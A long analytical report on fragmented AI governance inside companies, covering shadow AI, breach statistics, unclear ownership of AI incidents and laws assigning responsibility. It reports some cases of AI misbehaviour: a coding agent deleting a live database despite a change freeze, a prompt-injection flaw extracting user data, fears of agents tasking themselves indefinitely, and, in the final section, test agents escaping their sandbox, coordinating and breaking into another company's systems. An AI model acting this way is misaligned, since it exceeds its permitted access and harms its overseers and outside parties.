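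Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. A director at one large technology company, who did not work on ethics, had never consulted its fairness team. "Each team has its own standards and procedures," the director said, adding that a small team could not keep auditing every product. The point about capacity was reasonable, but the director also said that ethical issues rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

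The ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. They worked closely with product teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it meant that help went to teams that were already interested and may have needed it least. When ethics staff introduced fairness tests, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships the work depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried.

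These accounts come from a small and probably unusual group. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People who choose to work on AI ethics may also notice neglect more readily than their colleagues do.

Deng and colleagues later reviewed 161 papers published up to August 2025 and found progress. Work that had once depended on individual volunteers was becoming a regular job, with specialist roles, established fairness tests and mandatory checklists. Some practitioners' performance targets now included good documentation. But standards for documentation still differed between teams, and it was often unclear who was responsible for writing it. More than 100 of the papers described rules or tools that were too abstract to apply to development work, which was also the problem at the multinational.

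More than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Better links between units would do little to help a team that knows what to test but has no time to do it. The review can't show how much of the variation comes from each cause, because the research is mostly interviews and only two papers report controlled experiments. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, call for studies inside frontier labs, where working conditions may differ.

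Two recent studies of single organizations suggest why teams given the same document may still apply different standards. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on 11 governance and project meetings at a technology organization in 2023 and interviewed some of its staff. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt little connection to these tools and resisted using them. Improving a checklist would not have helped much if data scientists thought it didn't apply to their models.

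The other study, *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), examined a startup. Before the researchers held a workshop there, knowledge of AI governance was held mainly by one officer and in documents that colleagues rarely used. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants surveyed agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. So principles can fail to become procedures even in a small company with a single person in charge. Having 50 units probably makes the problem worse because each unit interprets the principles in its own way.

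### Justified and unjustified variation

Some differences between units' safety rules are desirable. A difference is justified when it exists because the units face different laws, affect different people or could cause different kinds of harm. If the units face much the same risk and their rules differ for another reason, such as who works there or how soon the product is due, the difference is unjustified. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues note that existing frameworks rarely address how much variation a company should accept. They propose combining a common minimum with local choice.

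Law gives the clearest examples of justified variation. Deng and colleagues point out that finance has its own definitions of discrimination and restrictions on collecting and using demographic data. If a group owns a lender and a clothing retailer, the lender may therefore be unable to run a fairness test that the retailer runs every month. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that organizations in different sectors differed most in governance. Regulated industries inherited rules from outside, while business-services firms with no regulator had to create their own. The study compared separate organizations, but a conglomerate can contain both regulated and unregulated businesses.

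Different risks can justify different rules, even under the same law. Testing how a system treats men and women matters much more for one that decides who sees a discount than for one that predicts how many coats a shop will sell. Requiring the test for both would take up specialists' time on a forecasting system that has little need for it.

Suppose two retail units in the same country use the same recommendation model for similar customers. One checks whether the model works equally well for different groups. The other checks only whether sales went up, because nobody on the team knew which fairness measure to use. The second unit's customers have less protection, and the difference is unjustified because both units have similar customers and are subject to the same law.

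One way to tell whether a difference in safety standards is justified is to ask what would make the unit change its rule. The difference is probably justified if it would take a new law or a different group of customers, and probably not if a new manager or a later launch date would be enough. The question works best before an incident, because almost any unit can find a plausible reason for its rule afterwards.

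Local culture is a harder case. Deng and colleagues describe research in which German practitioners linked their companies' ethical frameworks to the country's tradition of works councils, and a comparison in which Chinese practitioners were more optimistic about big data than their US counterparts. A unit that defends lighter testing by saying that people in its country worry less about AI should have evidence of what its customers want. Its own staff's opinions are a poor substitute, because engineers may have different priorities from the people their systems affect. In another study in the review, a representative sample of the US public put more weight on transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did.

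## Where does shadow AI come from, and what harm has been measured?

Safety standards only affect AI that somebody checks against them, so staff who use shadow AI bypass their own unit's standards as well as head office's. The Australian interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues give the fullest account of why staff do this. The leaders interviewed described a great deal of use and little damage. IBM's yearly studies of data breaches provide the best-known figures on harm, and put the average cost of a breach involving shadow AI at around $5 million. Much of the difference between these findings arises because IBM's studies include only companies that have had a breach.

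### Interviews at 27 infrastructure operators

Between December 2025 and April 2026, staff at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people at ten energy operators, ten water and sewerage operators and seven communications operators. More than half were executives or senior managers. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study.

All but one of the 27 organizations reported shadow AI. One interviewee estimated that 80 or 90 percent of people used it, and another admitted using it to prepare a technical report. Users included administrators with wide permissions over company systems. People mostly used public chatbots, especially ChatGPT, to draft and summarize documents, look up regulations or get help with code.

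The one exception credited its early and thorough blocking of unapproved tools. That may be correct, but its leaders could report only what they had observed, and they probably would not have seen an employee using a chatbot on a personal phone.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues recruited interviewees through professional networks and did not report how many raised each theme. They reasoned that counts could make the findings seem statistically generalizable, which interview findings are not, and might reveal sensitive patterns in how the organizations work or where they are vulnerable. The study is therefore more useful for explaining how shadow AI arises than for ranking its causes.

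### Why staff go around the approval process

Interviewees mostly described shadow AI as a sensible response to pressure at work. A chatbot saves time on routine writing, costs little or nothing, and is already on many people's phones. The company's own process is much slower. Some of these operators plan their spending in cycles of four or five years, so a tool that appears in the second year may not be funded until the next cycle. At one organization, staff were using their own subscriptions, and management intended to end this practice once it had bought Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work.

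Poor internal tools added to the demand for shadow AI. One organization had databases dating from the 1980s, and staff elsewhere looked for their own solutions when the approved tool could not handle their data. Executives also contributed by praising AI and encouraging experiments before any rules existed, which employees took as permission. In a survey covered in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favor speed over AI security controls. The survey does not show that staff act on their executives' preferences.

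Some shadow AI begins without any employee choosing it, for example when vendors switch on AI features in approved products. One interviewee complained that the only notice might be in small text, and another said that vendors change the underlying model whenever they want. A security team may find out only after staff have been trying the feature for days.

The leaders believed that most people who broke the rules did not know they were doing so. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using AI tools that their employers have banned. Both could be true of different workplaces, though leaders may also underestimate deliberate rule-breaking, because an employee caught uploading a file has good reason to plead ignorance. Training can help people who don't know the rule, while people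 who know it and find it unworkable need a better tool or a faster decision.

Only some of these causes are examples of organizational fragmentation. Better communication would help when IT's list of approved tools never reaches the people choosing one, or when an administrator receives a vendor's notice about a new AI feature but the security team does not. A five-year budget cycle is a different problem, because everyone involved may know what staff need and still be unable to buy it. Requiring more central approvals could make that problem worse.

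### How shadow AI weakens a company's control

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe three mechanisms. In the most familiar one, an employee pastes text or uploads a file to a public service, so the data leaves the systems the company controls and the company can no longer log what happens to it. Interviewees reported uploads of engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys. In one case the material was code containing personal information, which made the upload a privacy breach.

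Shadow AI can also arise inside approved software, when the software gains an AI capability that nobody has assessed or when staff put it to a new use. One interviewee worried that an assistant could work out a colleague's pay by combining information from files that an employee was allowed to open. Access controls restrict who may open each file, but usually not what someone could infer from the files together, so the employee could learn the salary without breaking any permission.

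The third is lost visibility, particularly when technically skilled staff install or build tools outside the review process. At one organization, people had set up their own retrieval-augmented generation systems, in which a model searches a collection of documents before answering. Management found out only when the builders wanted to share them. A private system may keep no log, so after an incident the company might be unable to tell which documents the system had retrieved or whose decisions it had influenced.

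None of the interviewees reported a major incident, and several called the incidents they had seen minor or benign, often because no customer data was involved. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think an infrastructure operator shouldn't judge incidents that way, since information about how a network runs can be sensitive even if it contains no names. They also warn that each harmless breach makes the next one easier to accept, much as Vaughan found with damaged O-rings at NASA. The interviewees may still be right about most uploads, since using a chatbot to help with training slides is unlikely to hurt anyone. The study did not trace what happened to any uploaded file.

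### Blocking, monitoring, training and supplying a tool

Most of the organizations combined several responses. A few blocked unapproved AI services in general, while others blocked particular ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was the only system that all the organizations blocked, and they did so on the government's advice.

A company can block a chatbot on its network and the devices it manages, but blocking doesn't reduce the workload that led employees to use it. An employee can still photograph a screen with a personal phone and send the picture to the same service. Suppose 1,000 employees use a public chatbot on work computers. The company blocks it, and 700 stop using it while 300 switch to their phones. The number of users has fallen by 70 percent, but the company's logs show a fall of 100 percent, and the company can no longer see what the remaining 300 are sharing.

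Whether the block helped this company depends on how it used its logs. If nobody read them, the company lost little useful information and now has 700 fewer users. If the security team used them to catch serious uploads and talk to the people responsible, the block may have done more harm than good. Several interviewees preferred not to block for this reason. One said that when people move to personal devices, "we can't have those conversations." Blocking probably still reduces bulk leaks, because photographing a 200-page document is much harder than uploading it.

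Monitoring was more common than blocking. It usually relied on data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material leaving the company. At one organization, the software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Staff have to decide which alerts matter. One interviewee said monitoring worked only "to some extent." Companies can also see from monitoring which tools their staff want, and some organizations used it to decide what to buy.

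Nearly all the organizations relied on training and workplace culture, which interviewees often considered more effective than technical restrictions. Many required training on generative AI. The courses focused on handling sensitive data and rarely covered shadow AI directly, so an employee could complete one and still not know whether a particular tool was allowed.

Many organizations' main strategy against shadow AI was to supply an approved tool, most often Copilot. This meets the demand for AI, because employees can do much the same work without sending data to a service the company has no agreement with. Some organizations restricted public tools only after providing the replacement.

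Shadow use nevertheless continued. At some companies, staff were already in the habit of using ChatGPT by the time there was a policy. Other employees found that the approved tool lacked a function they wanted or was hard to get access to. At one organization, managers responded to such complaints by pointing out that Copilot included some of the models people preferred. An approved tool also moves part of the risk inside the company, because an assistant with access to internal files could reveal one employee's pay to another.

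The comparison is based on leaders' impressions. No organization reported measuring total AI use before and after a change, and a company that counts only the traffic it can see will tend to overestimate how well blocking works. A company could test this more fairly by introducing an approved tool in some units before others and anonymously surveying staff about all the AI tools they use, including on their phones.

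### IBM's figures for 2025 and 2026

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organizations that had a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) covers 602 that had one in the following twelve months. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out both studies by interviewing people who knew about each breach. IBM sponsored, analyzed and published them.

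| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of any breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Had an AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Required strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Regularly audited for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |

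The 2026 figures on shadow AI and governance come from two summaries of IBM's report: *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the US law firm Baker Donelson, and *Policy without control* (2026), by the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery. Other press accounts contain errors. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives the average cost of a breach as $6 million, but IBM's announcement (2026) gives $4.99 million, and gives $6 million only for malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43 percent figure as a share of security incidents, while ComplexDiscovery treats it as a share of the organizations studied, which matches the question IBM reported in 2025.

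The question was whether the organization had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. In its announcement that year, IBM (2025) made a stronger claim, that one in five organizations had reported a breach "due to shadow AI." Only 44 percent of the organizations with such an incident said it had compromised data, or about 9 percent of the 2025 sample. The equivalent for 2026, using ComplexDiscovery's figure of 49 percent, is about 21 percent. The increase is still large, but both numbers are less than half of those in the headlines.

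The fall in required approval, from 45 to 38 percent, is much less certain. The 45 percent in 2025 applied only to the 37 percent of organizations that had an AI governance policy, so about 17 percent of the whole sample required strict approval. Neither Security Management, which describes the measure as required IT approval, nor ComplexDiscovery gives the base for the 38 percent. If the base is again organizations with a policy, the share of the whole sample fell to about 12 percent, and the two groups had only around 220 and 190 organizations. A seven-point difference could easily arise by chance in random samples of that size. If the 38 percent covers every organization in the study, required approval rose from about 17 to 38 percent of the sample.

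IBM's 2025 report also gives two estimates of how much shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches. Organizations that used a lot of shadow AI had breaches that cost $670,000 more, on average, than those at organizations that used little or none.

In the 2026 report, 19 percent of organizations said their governance and security teams coordinated their work on AI, a question not included in earlier reports. This figure relates more directly to fragmentation than the cost figures do. However, respondents could select several practices from a list, and ComplexDiscovery points out that not selecting this one does not prove that a company keeps the two teams apart.

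### Why breached companies cannot show prevalence or cause

IBM studied only organizations that had suffered a breach, so its studies cannot show how common shadow AI incidents are among companies in general or whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. The second question would require a comparison with companies that had not been breached.

IBM's method covers only companies that had a breach, so it can't show whether companies with a shadow AI incident are more likely to have one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies had a breach in a given year, and 43 of those 100 also had a shadow AI incident. IBM's method would produce a figure of 43 percent regardless of how many of the other 900 had an incident. If 387 of them did, the chance of a breach was 10 percent for companies with and without an incident. If only 90 did, the chance was about 32 percent for companies with an incident and 7 percent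 for the rest.

Investigators who go through logs and question staff after a breach may also find shadow AI that had nothing to do with the breach and would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Growing awareness of shadow AI could account for some of the rise between the two years. In 2025 another 11 percent of organizations were unsure whether they had experienced a shadow AI incident. Even if all of them had, the total would have been 31 percent, still well below the later figure of 43 percent. Each report also draws on a different set of organizations, so the rise can't be read as a change within one group of companies.

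The cost comparisons have a similar weakness, because companies with a lot of shadow AI may differ from others in ways that make any breach expensive, such as the country they are in. US organizations made up 11 percent of the 2025 sample and had average breach costs of $10.22 million, which implies an average of about $3.7 million for the rest. If 14 percent of the organizations with shadow AI breaches were American, rather than 11 percent, that alone would raise the group's average by about $195,000, which is about equal to the smaller estimate. IBM examined each cost factor in isolation, so we cannot rule this out from its figures.

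IBM acknowledges many of these limits. Its 2025 report states that the sample is not statistical, that margins of error do not apply, and that the selection probably favored organizations with more mature security programs. IBM also has a commercial interest in the results. The report recommends software that automatically discovers and governs shadow AI, and ComplexDiscovery notes that IBM sells the kinds of security product that the 2026 findings favor. Ponemon collected the data, which offers some protection, but IBM chose how to present it, and it made $670,000 the headline cost of shadow AI when a figure less than a third as large was available.

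The two bodies of evidence are compatible, since an organization can have widespread shadow use for years without anyone noticing an incident. Together they indicate that shadow AI is common even in closely regulated companies, that it has exposed confidential information, and that breached companies report it more often than they did a year earlier. It is unknown how much additional harm it causes.

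### Unapproved agents

Leaders at the Australian organizations had seen no shadow agents, and at least one of the organizations had switched off agent functions in its approved software. Leaders at the others may have missed shadow agents that were present. Monitoring for uploads to public chatbots could easily miss an agent that runs inside a purchased product and uses a company-issued account.

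IBM's 2026 findings suggest that many companies would struggle to notice such an agent. Limor Kessem's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (IBM, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the organizations studied were securing their non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses to reach other systems. ComplexDiscovery gives the figure as 46 percent for AI workflows. According to Baker Donelson, only 36 percent of the organizations securing these identities monitored how they behaved, which is about 17 percent of the full sample.

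These figures measure weak controls and do not count unapproved agents. Non-human identities include ordinary service accounts, which companies have used for decades, and most of them have nothing to do with agents. IBM published the figures after the Australian interviews ended, but the breaches took place no later than February 2026, so the figures are little evidence of whether shadow agents have spread since then.

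Counting such agents would be hard even with good records, because companies do not always decide what is allowed. In the earlier EY survey, roughly a quarter of companies let employees build or deploy agents without a company-wide policy, so an agent at one of those companies might be neither approved nor forbidden. ComplexDiscovery recommends searching sign-on logs and expense reports for undeclared AI services. This search would probably have found the hiring agent at the pump company, because the department was paying for a subscription that IT did not know about.

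## Who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong?

The pump company might have learned from an expense report that its hiring agent existed, but not who should act when the agent began sending files to strangers. Someone has to notice that an AI system is misbehaving, judge how serious the problem is, stop the system, repair it, and inform the people affected. These tasks call for different skills, so it makes sense for different teams to do them. But each handover takes time, and the system usually keeps running in the meantime.

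### A leak from a sales chatbot

In a hypothetical example, an office-furniture company has a chatbot on its website that answers questions about orders. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a routine update removes a filter from the database the chatbot searches. The chatbot then starts giving visitors another customer's name, address and negotiated price about twice an hour, day and night.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, a customer complains about the chatbot to the support desk, which apologizes and logs a "wrong answer." After three more complaints, a supervisor forwards them to the security team, which reads them on Tuesday. The security analyst doesn't know which records the chatbot can access and asks the data team, who reply on Wednesday afternoon. Security then rates the leak as serious and asks the web team to take the chatbot down. This would take five minutes, but the web team needs permission from sales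 because the chatbot brings in orders. The sales director is traveling and agrees at 10 a.m. on Thursday.

The data team restores the filter on Friday. The legal department first hears of the leak the following Monday, when someone asks whether the company has to notify customers. The chatbot's vendor keeps conversation logs for only seven days, so the logs from the first weekend are gone, and for more than 100 of the answers, the company cannot tell whose details were revealed.

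The chatbot ran for 73 hours after the first complaint, although the people involved did perhaps three hours of work on the problem. The response stalled because security could not judge the severity without facts that another team held, and the web team could not stop the chatbot without permission from a department that would lose money by giving it.

Now suppose the company had made one manager the chatbot's owner, with written authority to switch it off without asking anyone. The support desk sends her any complaint that mentions another person's data. At 10 a.m. on Monday, she knows no more about the leak than the security analyst did, but she switches the chatbot off and investigates afterwards. She is also responsible for making sure that others repair the chatbot and write to customers.

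| Task | Five teams | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Support, Monday 9 a.m. | Support, Monday 9 a.m. |
| Judging severity | Security, Wednesday | Owner and data team, Tuesday |
| Stopping | Web team and sales, Thursday 10 a.m. | Owner, Monday 10 a.m. |
| Repairing | Data team, Friday | Data team, Wednesday |
| Informing | Legal starts a week late, with logs missing | Legal starts on Monday, with full logs |
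| Answers that leaked data | 272 | 128 |

The owner would have prevented just over half of the leaks. Almost all the rest happened over the weekend, before anyone noticed, and only better detection would have prevented those. Companies often find such faults through customer complaints. Deng and colleagues describe recent studies in which AI teams worked with customer service staff to include user-reported incidents in their audits, but support channels are rarely designed for this.

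The owner will also sometimes stop the chatbot when no data is leaking. Suppose an hour offline costs $500 in lost orders, and a real leak exposes two records an hour, each costing the company $1,000. Pausing the chatbot for an hour then costs $500 and would prevent $2,000 in losses if the leak is real, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real leak is above 25 percent. The sales department would probably want to be much surer than that, because it would bear the $500 and little of the $2,000.

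### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A court can decide that a company must pay for its chatbot's mistake without finding out who inside the company should have prevented it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal did this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

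Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission." It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It therefore ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

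That settled legal liability, which fell on the company as a whole, but the decision does not identify who wrote the chatbot's answers, who maintained the bereavement page, or whether anyone was responsible for comparing the two. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. Somebody at the airline clearly knew the correct rule, which is the first condition for calling this a fragmentation failure. But the chatbot may have lacked the rule because two departments never spoke, or because one team ran both the chatbot and the page and made a mistake.

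The decision only partly shows how Air Canada handled the later tasks. Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot on February 5, 2023. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The decision doesn't record when Air Canada corrected the chatbot, or whether it contacted other customers who had received the same answer. Liability gives a company some reason to organize these tasks well, but having to pay C$812 is a weak incentive for an airline.

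### How often is ownership unclear?

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and related fields, ran the largest survey on this question, polling more than 3,400 people in those fields worldwide. A fifth did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Asked how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56 percent did not know, 32 percent said within an hour, and 7 percent said it would take longer. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, which covers the full poll, reports that 39 percent did not know whether their organization had a documented shutdown process.

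These figures measure what respondents knew, and an auditor may not have heard of a shutdown procedure that the operations team rehearses every month. Of ISACA's 681 European respondents, 59 percent did not know how fast they could halt a system and 21 percent said within half an hour. ISACA took this to suggest that at most organizations a compromised system could run unchecked for more than half an hour, a conclusion that goes beyond its data. Among respondents worldwide who gave a time, about four in five said an hour or less. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits if organizations feel unprepared.

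Still, it matters that these people don't know who is responsible, because many of them are likely to be the ones who notice a problem. Some of those who did name someone responsible may not have known whom to call either. The most common answer, from 28 percent, was the board or executives, who may be accountable for the harm but are unlikely to be available to switch off a chatbot.

Interviews help explain why ownership stays unclear. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) spoke to 15 people in AI-related roles in Ireland and the UK, at companies where AI was already part of the core business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, ten described departments that worked in isolation, and eight raised both problems. Some said that departments wanted another department to take responsibility for AI compliance and saw the paperwork as a distraction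 from their main goals. Staff in fields such as marketing tended to place accountability with outside suppliers or the compliance department.

Incentives are part of the problem, because a department that accepts the job gets extra work and possibly the blame. Showing each department what the others are doing would not make any of them more willing to accept it. The researchers drew their sample from their own professional networks, and the interviews dealt more with compliance than with emergencies, so the findings are only indirect evidence of how these companies would handle a leak.

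Responsibility can also go unassigned without anyone having avoided it. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) argue that the formal mandates of IT, security, legal and procurement departments predate AI and don't cover frontline employees' use of it, so no department is accountable when an incident occurs. The paper is conceptual, and the researchers have yet to test the idea with interviews and case studies.

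AI agents may make the problem more urgent. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists, who worried about agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to switch them off. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the specialists described fears rather than incidents.

Evidence about who is responsible at frontier labs comes mainly from their published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' documents, and nine of them received 25 percent or less on risk ownership. Microsoft scored highest, at 75 percent, because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives. Anthropic scored 50 percent because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer but does not specify whether this person owns all AI risks or only advises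 on them. A lab may have risk owners it doesn't name publicly, or it may name people who have little power in practice.

### Do the connections between systems lack owners?

Iyer (2026) argues in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* that the most serious and least covered failures occur where one team's AI output becomes another team's input, because nobody is responsible for the connection. For example, one team's model might give an order a 0.73 probability of being fraudulent, and another team's software might treat this as "fraud" and cancel the order. Each system works as its team intended, so if the second team complains, the first finds nothing wrong with its model.

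Iyer defines an "AI-native" team as one whose main outputs come from models and whose agents can take consequential actions without approval for each one. Iyer wrote code to represent such a team, a conventional software team and a hybrid, then scored how each would cope with a list of possible failures. For each failure, a team gets 0, 1 or 2 points each for its ability to detect it, contain it and escalate it to an accountable owner. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as low. The AI-native team had five low scores and the other two had none. All five disappeared when Iyer gave the AI-native team owners for the agreements about what each tool does, the chains of actions that agents carry out, and the connections to other teams.

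Iyer makes clear that these results describe a model, not real teams. The main finding holds only under the premise that AI-native teams currently lack these three kinds of owner. A team also scores higher for having an owner, even if the owner can do very little. In one of Iyer's cases, a model update makes the outputs more variable without changing their average, and the software that receives them starts to fail occasionally. The case scores 0 for detection, 1 for containment and 0 for escalation. Naming an owner would raise the total from 1 to 3, which no longer counts as low, although nobody could detect the failure any better.

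The evidence for the premise must come from elsewhere. Iyer asked three senior engineering managers whether the framework's categories and failures were recognizable or plausible, and they agreed in 90 of 94 ratings. This shows the framework makes sense to a few managers. Iyer also lists six public incidents and argues that they make the missing owners "visible in the public failure record."

| Incident | What happened | Evidence of a missing owner in Iyer's account |
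|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | A security flaw allowed hidden instructions to extract a user's data | None |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | A bug exposed users' chat titles and some subscribers' payment details | None |
| Replit, July 2025 | A coding agent deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes | None; the agent ignored an explicit rule |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 | The models' behavior changed between March and June without notice | None inside a company; the gap was between a vendor and its users |
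| Air Canada | A chatbot invented a refund policy | The airline disputed its liability, but nothing shows who ran the chatbot |
| Robodebt, Australia | A debt-recovery system treated averaged incomes as actual incomes | A clear mismatch at a connection, but nothing on who owned it |

Robodebt comes closest to supporting the claim. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts because an automated process treated an estimate as fact. Iyer acknowledges that the estimate was simple arithmetic rather than the output of an AI model. Robodebt was also a government program, not the work of an AI-native engineering team. The six incidents show that these types of failure happen, but not that missing owners caused them.

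The claim may still be right, and the General Motors ignition switch is an older example of a neglected connection. To test the claim properly, researchers would list who is responsible for each connection between a company's AI systems, then check whether the connections without an owner have more or longer incidents.

Whatever such a test finds, Iyer is right that a company needs someone with the authority to repair the damage on both sides of a connection. If the first team restores an older version of its fraud model, the orders the second team has already cancelled stay cancelled.

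### Laws that assign responsibility inside companies

Most liability law lets a company divide up the work as it likes, but three sets of rules, in the EU, California and the UK, limit that freedom.

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 26 requires a deployer to monitor the system and assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must inform them immediately after a serious incident.

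The article therefore covers noticing, stopping and informing, but it lets the deployer decide how to organize its staff. It doesn't require one person to hold all three duties, so a company could assign them to different departments and have the same delays as the furniture company. The pump company's hiring agent would probably count as high-risk if used in the EU, but the furniture company's chatbot probably would not.

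These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment published nine days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date. The requirement for competence, training and authority is unchanged in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

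California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its strictest rules to large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and describe the internal governance practices that ensure people carry it out. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

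SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, though it does not require companies to name an owner for each risk. The company must give the employee who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. This connects the people who notice a danger with those who can act on it, but a quarterly briefing would be too slow to stop an incident in progress.

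The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, comes closest to naming the person responsible. Regulators approve the people who hold the most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager for not taking the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken. The regime has no separate role for AI, so responsibility for an AI system falls to whichever senior manager runs that part of the business. At large firms this is often the chief operations officer, who is usually responsible for technology.

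Regulators have used the regime to fine a manager over a technology failure. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main technology supplier adequately. The case did not involve AI, but a senior manager who relies on a vendor's chatbot could face similar questions.

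### Can an owner become a scapegoat?

A company might also name an owner so that it has someone to blame. Suppose the furniture company lists a manager as the chatbot's owner but still requires the sales director's permission to switch it off. When the chatbot starts leaking data on Monday, the manager can only send emails. On Thursday, her colleagues ask her why the leak lasted three days. The company may even be worse off than with no owner, because the other teams assumed that she was dealing with it.

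This is a good objection to naming owners who lack the power to act, but not a good reason to leave all five tasks unassigned. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that organizations clearly define who has authority to take disruptive steps, such as disabling an application or pausing a model's training, and how teams should hand work to one another. According to a comment in a later ISACA release, an organization should likewise be able to establish quickly who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast. This advice is sensible, though neither source offers evidence that companies that follow it have shorter incidents.

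A company can test whether an AI system's owner has real authority over it by running a drill in which she has to switch it off without help. It should hold some drills at night or on a weekend, because someone who works 40 hours a week is on duty only 24 percent of the time. The furniture company's leak began at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Unless someone else has the same authority outside the owner's working hours, the chatbot has no effective owner for most of the week.

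The owner also needs protection when she stops a system and turns out to be wrong. With the costs assumed earlier, a pause breaks even at a 25 percent chance of a real leak, so up to three out of four such pauses could be false alarms without the company losing money overall. If her manager criticizes her after the first false alarm, she will probably wait for more evidence next time.

An owner with authority may still lack the facts she needs. The power to order a recall would not have exposed the General Motors engineer's false answer. It would be fairer to judge an owner by what someone in that position could reasonably have done, as the UK regime does. Penalizing an individual also need not let the company escape. In the TSB case, the bank paid a far larger fine than the individual did.

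A company also has to decide who can switch the system back on. If the owner shuts down the chatbot to stop a leak, but the sales director can restart it an hour later without the owner's agreement, the leak can resume.

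## Did divided knowledge contribute to the frontier-lab incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings as one of the causes. Better communication between teams would have helped if the warnings never reached the people who could act on them, but those people may have received the warnings and carried on anyway.

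### Who knew what at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On August 26, the same day as the blog post, OpenAI published a technical report with more detail on how its staff responded.

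| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Decision | Who lacked the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
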